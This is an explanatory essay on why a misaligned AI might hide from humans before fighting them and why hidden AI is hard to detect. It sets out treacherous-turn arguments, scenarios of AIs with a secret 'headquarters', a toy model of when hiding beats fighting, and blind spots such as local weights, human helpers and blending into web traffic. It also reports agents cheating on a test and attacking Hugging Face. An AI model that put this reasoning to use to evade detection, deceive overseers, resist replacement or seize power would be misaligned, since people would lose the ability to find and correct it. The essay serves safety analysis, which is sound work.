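# Why an AI system might hide from humans rather than fight them, and why hidden AI is hard to find

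## What it would mean for an AI system to hide

A hidden AI is an AI system whose existence, location or unauthorised activity is unknown to the people who would stop it. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field's concern is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers or users did not intend and would reject. Such a system might come into open conflict with humans, or it might go unnoticed for months or years while it gained money, computing power or influence. If it went unnoticed, people would have to discover the system or what it was doing before they could stop it.

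An AI system hides when its behaviour keeps people from learning that it is there or what it is doing. This definition follows the approach of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, which defines the relevant abilities by their observable effects. It defines deception, for instance, as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". Researchers who apply verbs like "hide" and "pursue" to software often add that they do not mean them in the human sense. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used AI products, uses such verbs as shorthand for computational processes and attributes no human-like intention or consciousness to the products. The practical difficulty of finding a hidden system does not depend on whether anything inside it resembles a person's wish to escape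 notice.

### Models, copies and agents

An AI model is physically a file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. During training, a developer's software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. After training, the file can sit on a disk without running. To get an answer from the model, someone has to load the file onto suitable processors and run it, which engineers call inference. The processors and the running time are together called compute.

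Most people use AI models only as part of a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and permission to take many steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index of AI agents only if it could work with little oversight, break a broad objective into smaller ones, change its surroundings through software, and handle vague instructions. The requirement on objectives was fairly easy to meet, since three tool uses in a row without step-by-step instructions were enough.

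Unlike a person, an AI system can be in many places at once. A company that sells access to a model runs many copies of it at the same time, perhaps in several buildings, and switching one off doesn't affect the others. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can start another copy that works just as well as the original.

What makes one AI agent different from another may not be in the model's weights at all. The essay *Personality self-replicators*, published in March 2026, looks at OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents. Everything particular to one OpenClaw agent, including its instructions and personality, is in a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a large model take up something like a terabyte, 20 million times as much. On a slow home connection, the text files would reach another computer in under a second, while the weights would take about nine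 days. If an agent copied its text files to a second server and started them up there, it would create a second instance of itself, but both instances would still send requests to a model running in some company's data centre. Even a single instance would therefore be in at least two places, the server that holds its text files and the data centre that runs the model. Deleting the text files would not affect the model, and if the company cut off access, the agent could continue with a different company's model.

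### Hiding one's presence and hiding one's aims

The literature on AI describes two kinds of hiding. A system can conceal that it exists or that it is running. It can also work in full view but conceal its aims, so that people who use it every day misjudge what it is working towards.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of detection methods on a similar contrast, between an agent that escapes its developer and accumulates compute and money elsewhere and an agent that an institution has installed on purpose. Its example of the second is a defence ministry that gives an AI system control over supplies and purchasing. The system starts to make decisions that depart from what commanders want, and when they question it, it gives reasons that satisfy them and obscure how much it now decides alone. The ministry knows where the system is, but it is hard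 to recognise that work which looks efficient no longer follows the commanders' wishes.

The ministry case covers more than concealed aims, though. In Bollinger and colleagues' account, the system is only trying to do well on the measures it was given, and officials lose track of what it is doing partly because they stop looking closely. A misaligned system that deliberately behaved well under observation would look much the same from outside, and would be harder to correct once someone noticed.

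Finding an AI's hidden aims and finding its hidden copies require different methods. An audit is an organised examination of a model to discover its aims or abilities, and auditors need access to the model to carry it out. An audit may reveal that a model is inclined to make secret copies of itself, but not where a copy is running. A search of servers may find a copy, but it won't reveal the hidden aims of a trusted agent that is doing its assigned job. Hiding aims can also lead to hidden copies, because an agent that conceals its aims may be given the access it would need to start a copy in secret.

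### Where an AI could go unnoticed

The nearest place for an AI to hide is its developer's own servers. An AI company's data centre runs a great many legitimate jobs at any moment, many of them started by agents, so an unauthorised copy could go unnoticed among them. The 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that developers might find this harder to prevent than the theft of model weights, because a very large file leaving the data centre is comparatively easy to spot. But a copy on the developer's servers would be easier to stop, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can, at great expense, shut it all down.

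Elsewhere, an AI needs a machine, which it could rent through an ordinary hosting account or take over by breaking in. How much an outsider could then see depends on the arrangement, and Bollinger and colleagues compare four:

- Where an organisation runs an agent in its own cloud account, the detailed records stay with that organisation and the model's provider. Outsiders see almost nothing unless there is a leak.
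- Where a software vendor builds the agent into a product, each customer sees a filtered view of its own activity and only the vendor sees the pattern across all of them.
- An agent that acts from a local machine but relies on a commercial model leaves a trail of connections to that model's provider. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered this the best external clue available, although legitimate programmers produce connections of the same sort all day long.
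- If the weights sit on the local machine as well, the external traces come close to zero. Early in 2026 that invisibility had a price, since several interviewees described the models that consumer hardware could run as extremely limited.

An AI could also hide behind human helpers. A helper can sign a lease, own a rack of computers, pass an identity check and open a bank account, and the official records will then correctly name a real person. *Personality self-replicators* lists persuasion, money and misguided ideology among the reasons people might help. Some helpers might not know they were dealing with an AI, and might think it was a client who preferred email.

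An unauthorised AI agent could also hide in ordinary web traffic by passing for a person, a bot (a simpler automated program) or an AI agent browsing on someone's behalf. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, November 2026) reports on 9.8 million visitors to websites that use the detection service run by Packer's company. Over 30 days, the service identified 44% of them (more than four million) as bots and 0.2% (roughly 20,000) as AI agents.

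The agents' makers give websites little help in telling these apart. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which summarises the agent index, 21 of the 30 products have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Leon Staufer, who led the index, says there that website operators can no longer distinguish a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a bot that copies content. That seems too strong, since Packer sells a service that sorts visitors into such groups. But the service's count includes only the agents it recognised, so it doesn't show how many were mistaken for people.

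### What finding one involves

Finding a hidden AI involves four tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Investigators have to notice an anomaly (activity that does not fit the usual pattern), recognise that an AI is producing it, establish which system it is and whose (attribution), and locate every copy.

Suppose an AI system is hiding on a server that a small web-hosting firm rents to an online shop. The shop has no customers, yet the server sends and receives data at a steady rate day and night. A technician notices and opens a ticket. She assumes the cause is a badly written price-comparison script, which is a sensible guess, because most of the alarms she sees have harmless causes and most of the rest come from scripts. The account belongs to a consultancy that pays its bills and answers emails politely, so nothing points her towards a particular model or developer.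 The firm closes the account for breaking its terms of service. Two other copies of the AI keep running at hosting firms abroad, and no one looks for them because no one has realised that an AI was involved.

Recognizing that an intruder is an AI matters when the AI may be running in several places. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that trying to distinguish agents from humans by their technical traces would be futile, and that defenders should treat an agent as they would a human intruder and ask whether its actions are harmful. This is sound advice for stopping a single harmful act, and the technician did stop something. But a human intruder whom a firm has locked out is outside, while an AI that loses one server may lose very little if copies are running elsewhere. Only someone who knows the intruder is an AI has a reason to look for those copies.

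An AI has no associates or ideology for investigators to trace, but it does have what Bollinger and colleagues call a lineage: a laboratory built it, and a particular deployment gave it room to act. Investigators could follow that lineage back early on, but attribution gets harder as the system acquires machines and accounts of its own that have no link to where it came from.

Locating every copy is the hardest of the tasks because investigators must show that no others exist. If they have shut down nine copies, they cannot tell from that alone whether there was a tenth. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that the most serious incidents may be ones that nobody can detect, attribute or recover from, and therefore calls monitoring after release necessary but insufficient. This is a judgement about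 hypothetical scenarios, and nobody has measured how often it would hold.

### Loss of control and rogue deployment

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside human control and humans cannot readily regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Others use it far more loosely, and one policy specialist complained to Bollinger and colleagues that it covers a "very wide spectrum". A loose definition includes both a chatbot that ignores one of its rules and a system that resists shutdown across the whole world. Apollo Research, a research group, has proposed grading cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. It calls a minor, easily halted failure a "deviation" and counts only damage that is both severe and persistent as strict loss of control.

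Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions, and such complex ones, that they can no longer supervise them in practice. Hiding belongs to the active form. They also distinguish misalignment from loss of control, because sufficient safeguards might contain a system whose aims are wrong. By the same reasoning, a hidden AI need not amount to loss of control. If an engineer could end an unauthorised program with one command as soon as she saw it, control has lapsed only until she sees it.

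The narrower term, rogue deployment, comes from the 2024 essay by Redwood Research, which applied it to any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures. Under that definition, a human can be responsible, such as a thief who runs stolen weights or an employee who skips the safeguards. From here on, the term has the meaning given in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026): "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. Every rogue deployment in METR's sense is a hidden AI, but not every hidden AI is a rogue deployment, because an agent with every permission it needs can still be doing something in secret.

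There are three main positions on what a misaligned AI would do with these opportunities. The first is that it would have good reason to stay unnoticed while it gained resources, and that human detection methods may be too imprecise to find it. The second is that it would act early, confront humans openly or try to bargain with them. The third is that humans would find it or it would stay too small to matter, which is close to the view of the experts who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

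## The case that an AI opposed to humans would hide before it fought

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* deals with AI systems far more capable than any human. Bostrom argued that a misaligned AI would behave well in a closed test environment if it could work out that good behaviour would get it released. He was answering the proposal that developers keep a new AI in such an environment and release it only after it has behaved well for a long time. He called the danger a treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and starts to pursue its own aims without warning once it is too strong for humans to stop.

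According to *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, an AI opposed to humans would turn on them once it could take what it wants by force and resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. Until then, it gets more by trading and cooperating with people than by fighting them, whether or not it cares about them. Its good behaviour during that time is therefore weak evidence about its aims.

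Bostrom expected the industry's own experience to make matters worse. While AI systems are fairly simple, the smarter ones are safer. A better self-driving car, for example, has fewer crashes. Engineers who saw this year after year would reasonably conclude that more capable systems are safer, and they would find no sign in their records of when this stopped being true.

Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that expected its developers to build a successor with similar aims might let them shut it down, and might even fail in a way that led them to trust the next design too much. An AI can also turn on humans without having pretended beforehand. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by giving good answers and earning money, because it has no other way. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure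 centres of the sponsor's brain would work better, and if it isn't yet strong enough to implant them, it hides the idea. Examining the AI a week earlier would not have revealed this plan, because the AI had not yet formed it.

A weakness of the argument is that almost any behaviour fits it. If an AI behaves badly, that is a sign of misalignment, and if it behaves well, it may be biding its time. At the extreme, nobody could rule out that a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding. But good behaviour is still some evidence of safety if hidden AIs sometimes slip up, because the longer people look without finding one, the less likely it is that one exists. How quickly that likelihood falls depends on how often a hidden AI would give itself away.

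### Strength in numbers

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI wins because it is superhuman. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs no more capable than people could also win if there were enough of them.

He assumed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. A developer that reused its training hardware could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware,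 and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky answered that if investors had put that much into a speculative project, at least as much again would probably be available once it had worked, and that cheaper compute would soon let somebody afford both. Another commenter, who had been suspicious of the figure, checked it a different way. For roughly the price of training a language model, a developer can have it write about as much text as it learned from, within a factor of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from a significant fraction of the text on the internet, so a human-level model of that kind could produce a comparable amount of human-level work. The commenter mostly came to agree with Karnofsky, but expected the number of copies to level off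 as developers ran out of new text.

A later objection is that the best models now need more compute to run, because developers get better answers by using more of it on each one. Toby Ord concludes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that rapid growth in this use of compute would reduce the impact of the first human-level models. If a human-level AI costs more per hour than a human, it can't easily pay for its own expansion. This would probably delay Karnofsky's scenario rather than prevent it. In work on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a system a thousand times too expensive to run in bulk would become affordable in under three years.

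Researchers have also estimated how many AIs the actual hardware could support. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) compared the amount of text that AIs process in a day with the amount a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimated about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that AIs could already do. In October 2026, Jason Li, also at Epoch AI, estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. Li's estimate is hard to compare with Karnofsky's because it covers the whole supply, while Karnofsky's covers a single developer in 2036. Hundreds of millions of AIs no longer seems far-fetched, but a hidden AI could use only a small part of this hardware.

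### Why the AIs would need somewhere safe

Copies of an AI in a data centre stop when someone cuts the power. Karnofsky devoted an appendix to how AIs might get around this, assuming for the sake of argument that they were trying to overthrow humanity and could coordinate with one another.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies create enormous numbers of AIs and put them to work throughout the economy because it is profitable. Most of the AIs behave well most of the time. Scattered incidents occur, but nobody gives up AI because of them. Karnofsky compares this to the period before a revolution, when people who want to bring down their government mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail and wait until enough others are ready to join.

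If the AIs revealed themselves at this stage, they would probably lose, because most of their servers would be in a few places where humans could attack them or switch them off. So before any open conflict, the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without interference. Human allies could provide it in their own names, and the AIs might win them over with threats, lies, valuable inventions or sincere promises of good treatment later. Or the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and pretend to be working hard on its business.

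In Karnofsky's account, the headquarters would have to stay secret only until the AIs were strong enough to survive discovery. Once it had weapons and enough human allies, he thinks, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People might know that the AIs there were seeking independence and gathering resources without knowing how many there were or what they intended. Other AIs could be underground, spread over many sites, or running on other people's machines without the owners' knowledge. When the conflict came into the open, AIs elsewhere would join in. Humans could shut down the ones they noticed, but would then lose the work those AIs had been doing.

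In Karnofsky's other scenario, humans move cautiously and run very few human-level AIs. That leaves most of the world's compute free for an AI that gets loose, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, and start earning money and acquiring more server space. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading. This scenario is more relevant to hidden AI because most of the steps after the break-in look like ordinary business. It is also easier for the AIs, because copies of one system don't have to reach an agreement with unrelated AIs.

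### How long the wait could be

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect an AI opposed to humans to wait until it can escape. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it was too late for anyone to respond. Its developer might not notice when it became able to escape, and by the time anyone did, it could already be in a rogue state's data centre or running as smaller copies on stolen computers. Such an AI would have to hide its aims until it escaped, and then hide where it was running.

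Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies would act on a warning. They write that companies that saw models planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Either reason can be sound in a particular case, but a company could keep giving them until a model was competent enough to succeed.

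The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines an AI that waits much longer. It is functionally immortal, so it loses little by waiting a few decades. It uses that time to make itself useful to power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, until people depend on it so heavily that they can no longer resist. People know where this AI is and keep giving it more to do, but they don't know its aims.

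Yampolskiy supports this by pointing out that evolutionary biology and behavioural economics often treat patience as a mark of intelligence. That argument seems weak when applied to AI. People who save for old age are intelligent, but they also expect to be old and care what happens to them then. An AI might have no long-term goals, even if it could last for centuries.

### A toy model of hiding or fighting

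A small calculation makes the logic easier to check. It is a toy model, with invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an AI that fights now would win with probability p. If it waits, then each month there is a probability h that people detect it and shut it down for good. If it lasts T months, it fights and wins with a higher probability, q. Its chance of lasting that long is (1 − h)^T, so waiting is the better choice when

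(1 − h)^T × q > p

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning if it fights at once (p) and a 50% chance if it first survives 24 months in hiding (q). Waiting is then better as long as its monthly chance of being caught (h) is below about 9.1%. If h is 5%, the AI has a 29% chance of lasting the two years and a 14.6% chance of winning overall, nearly three times its chance if it fights at once.

In this example, hiding is the AI's better choice even though it will probably fail, since people find the AI within two years about 71% of the time. Detection therefore has to be very good to remove the incentive to hide. But if several AIs hid independently, people would find most of them, so a long and competent search that found none would be real evidence that few such AIs existed.

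The length of the wait matters a great deal. With the same values of p and q, the highest monthly detection risk at which hiding still wins is:

| Length of wait | Highest monthly detection risk |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 31.9% |
| 2 years | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 3.8% |
| 20 years | 1.0% |

An AI that waited as long as Yampolskiy describes would thus have to be almost undetectable. Even if victory were certain after 20 years, the limit would rise only to about 1.2% a month. His AI might manage this, since it works in the open and has only its aims to hide, but it would have to hide them through roughly 240 months of daily use.

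An AI could also decide each month whether to keep hiding. With a 5% monthly risk of detection, another month of hiding is worthwhile if the AI's chance of winning grows by more than about 5.3% of its present value, say from 20% to just over 21%. Once growth falls below that rate for good, the AI does best to fight. It could therefore fight well before the point Bostrom describes, where human opposition has become hopeless, because an AI with a 50% chance of winning and little prospect of improving it has no reason to keep risking detection.

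The model also assumes that an AI has no chance of success once people discover it. If it could still fight after discovery, with its original 5% chance, its overall chance in the two-year example would rise from 14.6% to 18.1%. Waiting would then be better than fighting at once for any value of h, as long as q was larger than p. Whether an AI risks much by hiding therefore depends partly on how quickly and thoroughly people act when they find it.

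### Aims, patience and growth

None of this applies to an AI whose aims end with its current task. In a follow-up essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky discusses where longer-range aims would come from. He uses "aim" in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate, by choosing moves that fit into plans for reaching it. He expects developers to train AIs by trial and error on increasingly ambitious projects, such as running a highly successful company, and expects the AIs to develop some aims that nobody intended. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help an AI achieve nearly any of these aims. But he assumes for simplicity that developers take no specific precautions against this, and he notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%.

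The AI also has to be patient, valuing a victory in two years about as much as a victory today. Even fairly modest impatience can reverse the result. If each month of delay made victory worth 5% less, hiding in the two-year example with a 5% detection risk would be worth as much as a 4.3% chance of winning now, and the AI would do slightly better to fight.

Karnofsky describes how training could produce patience by accident. His example is an AI assistant told to buy a great television at a great price. It might get a better price by deceiving people. If the company that makes the assistant notices, it will train the behaviour away. But deception that nobody notices still gets a good price and a satisfied customer, so training rewards it. Over many rounds, this could leave an AI that deceives people less often and hides it better. Such an AI would hide because hiding had worked in training,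 and would not need to have calculated anything like the odds in the toy model.

Finally, the AI has to grow stronger while it is hidden. If it sits on one server and does nothing, its chance of winning in two years will be no better than today, and may be worse if people have improved their defences. But growing involves renting machines, moving money and dealing with people, all of which leave traces. The toy model uses a fixed monthly risk of detection. In practice the risk would probably rise with the AI's activity, so an AI that could either stay very well hidden or grow quickly might have great difficulty doing both.

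### Whether the AIs could conspire

Karnofsky's main scenario also requires very many AIs, working for different owners, to cooperate in secret. This assumption drew the most substantial criticism in the comments on his essay. One commenter argued that companies would have every reason to keep their AIs loyal and would use other AIs to supervise them. An AI at one company would have no special insight into an AI at another, whereas each company could examine its own AIs with every tool available.

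Karnofsky replied that this objection assumed powerful methods for making AIs do what their owners intend. He said that experts did not agree that such methods would exist, and that his essay was only about what would happen if AIs did turn against humanity. The commenter answered that the objection did not depend on such methods, because anything that helps AIs trust one another also helps people watch them. Karnofsky had suggested, for instance, that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. The commenter asked what would then stop a person from pretending to be an AI and asking about the plans.

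The point about email seems right, and it is a problem for any conspiracy that has to recruit strangers. It is a much smaller problem for copies of a single model, which start out with the same aims, if they have stable aims at all. When readers asked Karnofsky why AIs should have goals in common, he said there was no clear answer, but that shared goals were reasonably likely if developers built all the AIs in very similar ways. He added that he would feel "extremely nervous" if humanity's main protection was that AIs able to defeat it could not agree among themselves.

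Others thought people would see the trouble coming. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but pointed out that a population can go from peace to civil war quickly once people see a chance of winning. One reader replied that humans could change just as quickly, and that nearly all of them would be on the same side, unlike in a civil war. The reader didn't consider this a strong objection, given humanity's record on global problems. In the follow-up essay, Karnofsky compared the danger to a military coup, which is hard to see in advance because the plotters do their best to look loyal. Governments do sometimes uncover such plots, though, often because one of the plotters talks.

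The commenters also disagreed about how much time the AIs would need. One suspected that a hostile AI could take over a supercomputer and lie dormant, leaving nothing to notice except "an unexplained spike of activity one afternoon", and thought ten weeks would be long enough to prepare an attack. If ten weeks could raise the AI's chance of winning to 50%, then by the toy model it could accept a monthly detection risk of over 60% for so short a wait. Another commenter thought an attack could not be prepared that quickly, because an AI that killed or disabled everyone would soon lose the power stations it ran on. It would first need robots that could run a basic economy and build more robots, perhaps a million of them. A third thought it could manage with fewer resources, living off existing computer chips and scrap for as long as 30 years before it had to make new chips. Even so, it would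 need some robots from the start, and in 2022 none existed that could do the work. The longer an AI has to wait for them, the more chances people have to find it, and the more likely it is that someone builds a rival AI.

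## The case that it would act early, act openly or bargain

Developers regularly retrain and replace their AI models, which the toy model of hiding or fighting left out. An AI on its developer's servers could lose its chance to seize power even if nobody suspected it, because engineers might train different aims into it or replace it with a newer model. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI in this position may have to act before it is ready. The first attempt to seize power could then come from a system that is still worse than humans at many tasks, and people would have a better chance of defeating it.

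### The risk of replacement

Suppose the AI in the two-year example faces a monthly replacement risk r as well as the detection risk h. Waiting is then the better choice only when

((1 − h)(1 − r))^T × q > p

If both risks are 5% a month, the AI has an 8.5% chance of lasting 24 months and a 4.3% chance of winning overall, down from 14.6% without the replacement risk. Fighting at once gives it a 5% chance of winning, so fighting is now slightly better than waiting.

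The two choices are equally good when r is about 4.4%, and real replacement rates could be slightly above or below that. According to *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their models in public use for a median of about 1.5 years. At a constant rate, that would be a replacement risk of 3.8% a month, which would make waiting worth 5.8% and hiding the better choice again. But the companies have recently been retiring models much faster, and they drop internal research versions even sooner.

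The risk of replacement also makes long waits much less attractive than short ones. With both risks at 5% a month, an AI that needed only six months to reach a 50% chance of winning would still do much better to wait, with a 27% chance overall. Yampolskiy imagines an AI that plans to wait 20 years. It would have about one chance in 220,000 of avoiding replacement, even if nobody was looking for it, so his scenario requires owners who almost never upgrade.

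People who expect hiding can answer that the AI could first copy itself out of the company, where its developer could no longer retrain that copy, and hide afterwards. But newer models would keep appearing, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has pointed out that an escaped model becomes outdated. Even with no replacement risk, a two-year wait at a 5% detection risk is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning by then is above 17%, and it might not be that high against rivals and defences that are two years newer.

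Retraining may also threaten an AI's aims less than it seems to. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a "goal-guarding hypothesis", under which an AI that deliberately scores well in training keeps goals close enough to its present ones that it would want them promoted later. If the AI scores well whatever its aims are, training puts no pressure on those aims to change. The forum essay casts doubt on this, because training would not preserve the aims either, and they might drift as a side effect. An AI that expected slow drift would have to weigh it against its growing strength. In the toy model, drift has the same effect as impatience, since a later victory is worth less by the AI's present aims.

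### AIs with no long plan

All of this assumes an AI that works out its odds and acts on them. One commenter on the forum essay expected the first AIs capable of a takeover to be less consistent, with some breaking out early and others waiting, whether or not it made sense. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would be fairly rational. Someone replied that an AI could reason well about the world but badly about its own future, because training might never have selected for doing that well.

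An AI can also do serious harm without any plan for the future. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on their task, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack to get the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that turned to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard. On that account, the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no long-term project to protect by keeping quiet. Hugging Face noticed the attack and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.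 The AI agents that people found on a public wiki in 2026 even signed their posts.

Incidents like these are weak evidence about how many AIs hide, because we hear only about the ones that someone noticed. The agents also went unnoticed for a while without needing much patience. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May. An AI that cares only about its current task may still hide what it is doing until the task is finished, like Karnofsky's television-buying assistant. The incidents suggest that much of the harm from AI in 2026 came from systems that didn't wait to act. They are weaker evidence about more capable systems that can plan further ahead.

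### Dependence on humans

An AI that still depends on humans for electricity, repairs and new chips might do better to trade with them than to fight. A commenter on the forum essay lists other things an AI could do before gambling on a takeover, such as asking for legal rights or publishing arguments for its values. Those arguments might keep influencing people even after its developer deleted it. All of these strategies require the AI to be fairly open about wanting something different from what humans want.

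Depending on humans gives an AI a good reason not to fight them, but a much weaker reason not to hide from them. A hidden AI can buy electricity and server space like any other customer, and the technician who replaces a failed disk doesn't need to know that an AI is using it.

The protection also lasts only as long as the AI depends on humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI that doesn't care about humans and gives them resources only to keep up its own output. If the AI could produce 70% as much without them, their cooperation would be worth 30% of its output, so it would give them at most 30% of the resources. That is enough if humans need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI. Once the AI could produce 90% as much alone, it would give up at most 10%, which is too little. Humans could also get better terms by threatening to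 harm the AI, but the same harm matters less to an AI that produces more. Mohseni compares humans to the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

Even while an AI needs humans, it may not need all of them. In Mohseni's model, groups that can supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Only groups that control something the AI can't get elsewhere keep their bargaining power, which might mean a few chip makers and very few other people.

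One counterargument is that an AI has less reason to harm humans once it no longer needs them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, but expects an AI with open-ended goals to compete with humans for land and energy.

### How bargaining could fail

Most conflicts never become wars, because wars destroy things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this would hold between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He uses the bargaining model of war from political science, in which two sides either divide a pot of resources or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the pot, to each side. Both do better with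 any split that gives each more than 40%.

Bargaining works only if the two sides roughly agree about their odds of winning a war, and Goldstein gives many reasons why humans and AIs might not. Scores on AI tests don't translate into those odds. Nobody has fought such a war before, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue their goals. Many people may also assume that AIs will always have to be obedient, and so see no need to bargain. Both sides also have a reason to bluff.

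Concealment makes this worse, because it can lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose the AI in the two-year example has survived in hiding, and its chance of winning has risen from 5% to 50%. If people still believe the chance is 5%, they expect a war to leave them with 0.95 × 0.8, or 76% of the pot, so they will concede at most 24%. The AI expects 40% from fighting. No split satisfies both, although many would if people knew the AI's real chance of winning. The AI could tell them, but they might think it was bluffing, and evidence that convinced them might also show them where to attack.

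Even if humans and AIs agree on each side's odds of winning a fight, bargaining can fail when those odds are about to change. When AIs are getting stronger, people know that the AIs could later renegotiate any deal on better terms, so people may prefer to attack while they can still win. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example. The AIs can also foresee such an attack, and might attack first. Bargaining over an off switch is especially hard, because an AI that accepts one weakens itself in every later negotiation.

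Goldstein considers sudden shifts in power more dangerous than gradual ones, which rational opponents may be able to handle by adjusting their terms. A hidden AI would look like a sudden shift to the people who discovered it, even if it had grown slowly for years.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both have them. AIs may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But an AI that was safe because nobody could find it would risk that safety by moving there.

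People who expect AIs to hide can accept nearly all of this analysis, because concealment may make war more likely and still be the best choice for each AI. Mohseni shows how this could happen even with well-meaning systems. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then a highly capable AI gains by appearing weaker, whatever its aims, as long as it loses little by pretending and the pretence is unlikely to fail. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

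### Legal rights

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. An AI could then get some of what it wants through lawful trade and would have something to lose in a war. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib says, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

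*How to Count AIs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to hiding. It proposes the "A-corp", a company-like legal entity through which AI agents could own things, and argues that courts could watch an A-corp, confiscate its assets and dissolve it. One objection is that A-corps would give a misaligned AI the resources it needs for a treacherous turn. The paper's answer is that a capable misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways.

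This might work well for an AI whose aims people could live with, but one whose aims they would reject would have to expect the confiscation, and might put into its A-corp only what it could do without. It could also run a lawful business and a hidden copy at the same time. Salib and Goldstein also set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans. Mohseni thinks property rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules.

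### Paying an AI to reveal its aims

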